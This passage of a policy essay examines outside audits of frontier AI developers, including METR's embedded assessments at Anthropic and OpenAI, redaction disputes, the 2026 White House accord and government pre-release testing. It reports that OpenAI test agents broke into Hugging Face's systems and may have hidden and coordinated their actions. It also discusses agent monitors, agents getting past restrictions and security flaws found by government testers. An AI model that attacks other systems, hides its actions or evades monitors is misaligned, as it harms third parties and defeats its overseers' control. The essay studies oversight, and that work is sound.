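Some of these measures can conflict with an auditor's independence. A developer that logs every query can learn the auditor's tests and prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure systems that also stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests. By January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a system that protects both sides, but only on small models not in commercial use. Until such systems work at full scale, developers and auditors can rely on managed access, as inspectors at weapons sites do.

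The security objection is strongest for the most capable models, because a thief could run them without the developer's monitoring or filters and endanger the people the audit was supposed to protect. Suppose again that an audit reduces expected harm by $100 million a year. If a leak of the weights would do $10 billion of harm, the audit is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1% annual chance of a leak, ignoring what the audit itself costs. If a leak would do $50 billion of harm, the limit falls to 0.2%.

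Nobody has good figures for the risks of giving an auditor access, but a developer already manages similar risks from its own staff. If it trusts hundreds of employees with a system, a carefully supervised auditor should add little risk. If only five people can touch the weights, an auditor adds more, and the developer could reasonably have one of those five run the auditor's tests while the auditor watches. Objections based on these risks usually support limits on how an auditor works. To justify refusing every auditor, a developer would have to show that none of the safer arrangements would let an auditor answer the question they were brought in to investigate.

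### Models that anyone can inspect

Outsiders can look inside an open-weight model without permission and repeat one another's tests on the same version. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because Meta could not stop their work by closing an account.

Auditors can also practise on open models and take the methods they develop into a closed laboratory. All four language models in the lie-detection experiment had public weights. The experiment's results may not carry over to closed models, since they varied considerably even among those four.

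An open model gives criminals the same access as auditors. In 2023 someone used the open model GPT-J to build WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and scam messages. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or cut off a criminal's account, although criminals have also misused closed models. People who have downloaded an open model can keep using it even if the developer later releases a safer version.

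Publishing the weights is a poor substitute for an audit if the model might be very dangerous. Outsiders would have an excellent chance of discovering the danger, but by then the developer could not withdraw the model. Even an open-weight model is closed until its release, and an auditor who examines it before then can still give the developer a reason to keep the weights private.

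## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access like that of its employees. Most of the evaluators came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to the paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic's engineers could have examined the system at any time, so this single visit is direct evidence that an outsider can find problems that a system's owner has missed.

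### Six days at OpenAI

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had sole control of the models, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

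No customer could have tested the model that did most of the damage. It was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting either. OpenAI nevertheless asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms:

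- Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.
- They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and everything else was out of scope.
- OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from June 26 to July 13.
- They could not send any queries to the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
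- They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour.

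The evaluators could still learn a good deal within these limits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the evaluators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the run that had produced each one. OpenAI supplied all the data, so without this check they could not have told a full set of transcripts from a flattering selection.

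The first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers noted in their drafts that transcripts were missing. OpenAI then invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simpler and broader search. They got this extra access partly because they could write about what was missing. But OpenAI could have refused, and they would then have had to publish with the gaps.

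The terms left out most of what people at risk from another incident would want to know. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. They did not ask whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone else, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that similar misbehaviour went back to May, during training, and that its own systems were still being compromised after July 13, but both fell outside the agreed scope. So did checking OpenAI's reason for starting the period on June 26. This is similar to the owner of the gas tank letting an engineer reconstruct last year's leak but not look at the repaired valve.

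Six days was also very little time for so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, although some of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. METR prominently disclosed that the AI agents were unreliable readers, which helps, but people reading the report still cannot tell which errors slipped through.

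OpenAI published its own 37-page account on August 26, the same day as the researchers' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand or checked its claims, so METR's report did not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had validated its key findings.

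### Two pledges and a month of negotiation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an ongoing arrangement and considered the evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, and the AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for credible assessments, as Charnock and colleagues recount.

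The pledges also covered what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Editorial control is a developer's power to approve, cut or block what an outside evaluator publishes.

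Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

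Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

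The story relies on unnamed people describing private negotiations, but Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of it. A firm that needs Anthropic's approval to publish is under editorial control. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a new evaluator could easily misread a test result and publish something false. But Anthropic could address that risk with a right to point out errors and to publish a response if the evaluator disagrees. A right to approve reports also lets a company withhold an accurate one.

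Stan adds that, according to one contract Reuters saw, the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent. If that is right, at least some developers have accepted much looser terms than those under discussion in early October.

The companies also discussed having their staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation would make theft harder, but an employee might hesitate to report a problem to an evaluator while a colleague from the security team was watching. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could send different staff to each company, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would know one company well and have nothing to compare it with. Comparison helped at Davis-Besse, where the hole was found because regulators had learned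 of cracks at another plant.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of the developer's competitors. A similar US rule bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from accepting paid work at banks they have supervised. The developer's ordinary employees may be able to move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under a strict waiting period could in some respects pose less risk than they do.

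On October 15 Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's pledge. It had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

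Under these terms Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed.

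Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' working arrangements, such as their desks and laptops, better than it fits their powers, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visits at will.

### Which redactions protect a method

A redaction hides a risk if the missing detail would change a reader's estimate of the danger, and protects a method if the detail would barely change that estimate but could help a competitor. Some details would both help a competitor and change the estimate. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the secrets the companies most want to keep are sometimes the facts an evaluator needs to assess the danger, and that this can lead to disputes and redactions.

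OpenAI's redactions after the Hugging Face incident mostly seem meant to protect a method. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word, because a competitor might learn from the rest. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and labelled them as paraphrases, so the public still learned how the agents had reasoned. METR also stated that, except where the report said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

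A second METR assessment, which is a harder case, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than anyone outside expects. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

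Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of publicly available models alone could mean that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Adding the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders could not see, rules this out.

But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed from the public report a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's right to redact was much broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so it may have run on older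 terms.

Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If a rival could use the data to speed up its research, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was there to measure. People exposed to a hazard need only an expert's conclusion about its safety, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

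However, a verdict is enough only if another competent engineer would probably have reached the same one. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outside experts cannot offer a different interpretation of data they have never seen. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Rivals would like to know what limits Anthropic's research, but so would anyone trying to estimate how much time is left to prepare.

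Anthropic's own August risk report looks more like a case of hidden risk. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

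The public sentence was not false, and it matched what Anthropic thought most likely, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company felt. It is hard to see what the omission protected, since a rival who already knew the figure was below two would gain almost nothing from learning that it was just below. A reader worried about crossing that line would learn a great deal. The difference became known because an outsider had read both versions.

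METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact that document too, and the disagreement still appeared in it. This is the best evidence from 2026 that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion under a developer's terms, though it doesn't show how many unwelcome details were left out.

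One way to police redactions is to let the evaluator judge them. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Another way is to show the full text to someone bound to secrecy who does not depend on the company. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, thinks Congress should subpoena the redacted text from Anthropic. A small technical agency might be a better reader, because secrets are not very safe with a legislature, but either would let someone other than METR examine the evidence.

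### Who the evaluators depend on

When the evaluator decides whether a redaction is fair, the public has to trust the evaluator. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Stan calls Faculty the company's first, although METR had already spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

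Anthropic's doubts about its own arrangement are well founded, since auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may meet that standard because it can survive the loss of one client, but it still has a reason to want the next contract.

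METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It accepts free use of the companies' models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits on the Hugging Face investigation. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months; the credits equal roughly half a per cent of that.

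METR depends much more on access. It cannot assess a company that keeps it out, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A commenter on the forum version of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that the investigation was not independent in any sense because OpenAI could redact passages it disliked. The commenter added that if OpenAI disliked the result, it could end the arrangement, limit future access or stop providing free credits.

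METR had already conceded part of this in a footnote. It wrote that it had been "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

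The evaluator was probably not captive. The report described in detail how OpenAI's agents had cheated and attacked another company, which OpenAI probably disliked, and a captive evaluator would probably not have admitted to feeling pressure. But the admission does show that pressure can affect how an evaluator writes. If the evaluator has already softened the paragraph around a finding, the company has no need to delete the finding, and no redaction statement will record the softening. The further disclosure METR promises in its conflict-of-interest policy cannot fully solve this problem. METR would be freer to offend a company if the company could not deny it access afterwards.

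IT之家 reports that some critics of Anthropic's arrangement point to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation instead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. A bad report just before the sale could cost its owners far more than any evaluator's fee, so the company has a strong reason to care how the report is worded.

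Secrets can also leak from an honest evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality; at the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. Even so, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems in 2026. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. A developer can reasonably cite these incidents when it asks evaluators to work in its building on laptops it provides, but they are not much of a reason to control what evaluators write.

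Independence and access are also of little use to an evaluator who does not know what to test. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Although Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, the Gujarat experiment supports her point about repeatable tests. As far as the public record shows, no second team has repeated METR's work inside either company.

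### A fuller design for embedded assessments

The paper by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, sets out seven choices that developers and evaluators should settle before a visit: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind them, what they publish and whom they alert if they find something serious. The 2026 visits fell short of the paper's recommendations in several ways:

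| | Recommended | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | Agents' behaviour in one incident | How much AI speeds up research |
| Duration | Continuous | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Access | Like that of employees who assess similar risks | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews | Extensive internal data, and interviews |
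| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | One detailed report | A detailed report and a review |
| Redaction | Only a narrowly defined right | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |

The recommended subjects concern how a developer uses AI inside the company. An evaluator would check whether monitors cover the agents' important actions and whether staff follow up on warnings. She would also test whether agents can get past their restrictions and whether models behave as intended from training onwards. Charnock and colleagues chose these subjects because the risks are pressing and outsiders can hardly study them without access like an employee's. They want later assessments to cover more, including the protection of model weights and any future agreements to slow development.

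Evaluators' access could range from a fixed visit to a permanent presence. Visits could happen at the developer's invitation, on a schedule, after an incident or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because models, tools and permissions change quickly. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents. A permanent presence also removes much of the need for unannounced visits. OpenAI could prepare for three short visits in July and August, but a company would find it hard to behave unusually well all year in front of people who use its internal tools.

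Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. This rule would have helped at OpenAI, where the agreement excluded whole subjects in advance. Each public report would describe its scope, evidence, limits and uncertainties, and list any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions.

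If the evaluators found something serious, they would first tell a named senior employee responsible for safety. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would publish its response and report on its progress. As this arrangement matures, Charnock and colleagues want the gravest unresolved concerns to go to a government body. Until then, even those concerns would go no further than the company or a body connected with it. That may be enough when the problem is a faulty monitor, but perhaps not when it involves a model that the company badly wants to release.

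The paper offers several ways to limit the risks that worry developers. A court could demand an evaluator's notes, for example, just as a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators could promise to warn the developer of such demands and ask the court to keep the material confidential. The developer could check reports for factual errors and publish a reply. The paper also mentions an exit clause, but this would be a mistake because it could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish their findings.

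Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and developers use exit clauses to stop half of those 20 reports. The public then sees 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, describe a serious problem, although the true share is 20%. If evaluators could announce each withdrawal, readers would at least know that ten reports were missing.

Charnock and colleagues also see a problem with leaving the whole system voluntary. A developer that admits evaluators risks embarrassment and lawsuits over what they find, and it can avoid both by keeping them out, so careful companies may offer less access or none. But companies also have a commercial reason to admit evaluators. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and a visit that prevented one such incident could easily pay for itself, though a company will value the visit only if it expects such an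 incident.

### Whether a pledge meets the duty

A developer can meet a duty of access without promising anything, by letting qualified outsiders in and letting them publish what they find. The 2026 visits partly met this duty. METR's autumn assessment gave the public a better-founded estimate of Anthropic's pace than the company's own report had. The investigation at OpenAI established much of what the company's agents did during about a week in July, but not whether they could do it again.

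A pledge is different because, until evaluators arrive, people at risk have only the owner's word. If the owner can also change the terms after seeing what the evaluators have found, even a favorable report loses some of its value, since readers cannot tell whether there was no problem or the owner narrowed the questions to avoid one. Amodei's and Altman's pledges therefore do not meet the duty by themselves. Within weeks, both companies were seeking control over publication that was hard to reconcile with their public statements. By October 19, OpenAI had still not published a plan for embedding evaluators, according to IT之家.

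Developers need some freedom to change their terms, because nobody has much experience of these assessments and a rule that seems sensible in October may prove unworkable by spring. But it matters when they can make changes and who finds out. If a developer publishes its terms before the evaluators start, keeps to them until they have reported, and announces any changes for the next visit, a reader can tell how far to trust a clean report. Anthropic came fairly close to this in its October terms, which gave up its veto, named at least some of the categories it could redact, and left METR free to object in public.

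Anthropic still wrote those terms, and it can write different ones next year. A contract with METR could bind Anthropic to the current terms for a while, but the people at risk would not be parties to it. If Anthropic broke the contract, METR would have to decide whether to sue the company whose permission it needs for its next assessment.

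## The White House accord and voluntary testing by government

A promise that several rivals make together in front of the president is harder to change quietly than Anthropic's terms for METR, which Anthropic can rewrite next year without asking anyone. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed such a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

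### Four commitments

The accord fills two pages, one of which holds the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
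3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The controls correspond to a duty to make the hazard safe, and the internal team corresponds to a duty of self-inspection. The board committee receives reports, but its members are the company's own directors, so only the external audit involves an outsider.

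Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report that follows the accord's text closely, describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a monitor to read 5% of its agents' actions, an auditor who confirms that the monitor reads 5% has done the job, even if the dangerous actions are in the other 95%.

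The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense, and committed to them whether or not that happens.

Calling the promise "morally binding" means that people can fairly complain if it is broken, even if no court will hear them. The companies made it partly to give customers and the public confidence, so the public could complain if a company hired no auditor. The public would have much weaker grounds to complain about a poor audit, because the companies promised so little about what a good one involves.

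### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

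On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
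| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The last commitment is the least firm, because each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

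Each company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditor criticises the drafts, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before its auditor had started work.

### What the companies can still decide for themselves

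The accord and the December dates leave at least five questions open:

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | The auditor must be independent, but nobody has defined the word | Hire a firm that also sells it consulting |
| What can the auditor examine? | No terms of access | Offer interviews and slides but no logs |
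| When must the work end? | No date | Release its next model before the audit is finished |
| Who reads the findings? | The board committee | Publish nothing, or only a favourable summary |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty | Miss a deadline and announce another |

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues that two developers could both fulfil the accord with assessments of very different quality. She imagines a developer that hires an evaluator, agrees a narrow scope with it and receives a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though the main risks were outside its scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work.

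Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assessment that such rules would encourage, as Desai states in the article. Other commentators also have services to sell. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, calls for rules partly because a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), by four people at the accounting and consulting firm EY, advises boards on more active oversight of AI, which EY sells help with.

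The auditors may be right despite these interests. The careful auditors in Gujarat did have higher costs than rivals who made up their readings. But an audit firm has a reason to prefer rules based on accreditation, which it already has or can easily get, over rules based on skill at testing frontier models, which it may lack.

Professional model evaluators have asked for some of the same things. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out eleven days before the accord. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. The conditions are for evaluators who work inside a company, and some signatories would benefit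 from more such work. But the signatories and Desai compete for that work with different skills, so their agreement that the companies should define independence deserves some weight.

A company that breaks its promise might still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned would risk enforcement. The risk would be fairly low if the developer had commissioned a weak audit, because a claim of independence is hard to prove false when nobody has defined "independent."

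### Why a government might prefer a pledge

Voluntary promises have the advantages of speed and the companies' own knowledge. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. Congress had produced no comparable law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that changes in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start and not "the only thing we will ever do".

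Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. That is a reasonable view of a one-page text. A company can also revise a pledge within weeks if it requires the wrong test, while a bad test written into a statute can stay in force for years.

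Trump made the argument from knowledge when he told reporters that the models are very complex and that it is "very hard" for somebody to come and get into them. He is right about the difficulty, but it is also a good reason to give outsiders more time and better access, because people who cannot understand a hazard themselves depend more on whoever can. The accord is based on the assumption that a competent outsider can learn something useful.

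A company may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the company already had the relevant knowledge but lacked someone who could make it act. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. An auditor who reports to the board might have helped in a case like OpenAI's, but only if the directors were willing to slow the company down.

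### Government testers

Developers can also voluntarily let a government agency test a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science ministry and has no legal power to demand a model. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department set up under another name.

Government testers avoid two of the problems with hired auditors, because the developer neither picks them from competing firms nor pays them. They can also use classified knowledge. A government laboratory can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous or confidently wrong, which a private auditor may be unable to do.

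OpenAI reported in September 2025 that tests by the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another kind of attack, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is the developer's own account of a success, so it gives little evidence of how often testers find nothing or how developers react to findings that are harder to fix.

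Government access to models has been less dependable. In November 2023, leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain that governments should help test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute pre-release access. By the end of 2024, British and American government testers had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in 2026 the British institute could read Astra's raw chain of thought. Developers have become more willing to give access, but they remain free to refuse it.

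Britain's most recent AI pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, does not change this, because it concerns how companies develop AI, and pre-release testing is a separate arrangement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the companies that signed. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

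In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend for even their lowest level of access, so testers would have almost no time to spare for setup problems or other delays.

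The public cannot read the framework. On September 9, a group of advocates told Trump that it "must be public" and that the government should develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Two months later, the administration was still keeping it secret, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

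The American testing centre reportedly answers to the White House. That direct link could help if testers find something urgent, but it also places technical staff under political officials who may want a model released before a rival country's, or may have quarrelled with the company that made it. Unless the testers' findings are public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials based a decision on them.

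### When a voluntary test works like a licence

The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

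The objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. A government that asks to test a model, and can separately order it off the market, doesn't need to make threats. A developer that has seen a rival's models disappear for nearly three weeks will probably agree to the test, wait for the result and make any changes that officials suggest. It will then have done everything a licence applicant does, without the protections of a licensing law, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

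A developer that agrees to testing also gives up a legal protection. Officials generally need no warrant to search a place whose owner consents, so the developer never gets the hearing that the hotel owners won in *Patel*.

Secret rules are likely to favour large firms. A company that meets officials every month can learn what they expect, while a newcomer has to guess. Delays would also hurt newcomers more, since a start-up with six months of cash left would use up a sixth of it during a thirty-day wait that would barely affect Google.

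The American government could publish which models it wants to test, how long it may take and what happens if a model does badly, while keeping the test questions secret. Defenders of the framework can fairly argue that some secrecy is necessary, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. They can also fairly argue that a delay of up to 30 days is much milder than a licence, which an agency can refuse indefinitely. Neither point justifies hiding the whole framework. Anyone can read the rules under which international inspectors enter chemical plants, even though the plants' recipes stay secret.

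The licensing objection therefore applies much more strongly to the present American arrangement than to government testing in general. A published statute might give developers more protection than a voluntary system that they don't feel free to refuse.

### An industry body with the power to inspect

The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. One proposal would go further by creating an industry standards body modelled on financial self-regulation. The obvious American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and its staff know the industry. A similar body for AI could employ testers that no single developer had chosen, and could warn all its members about a fault found at one of them.

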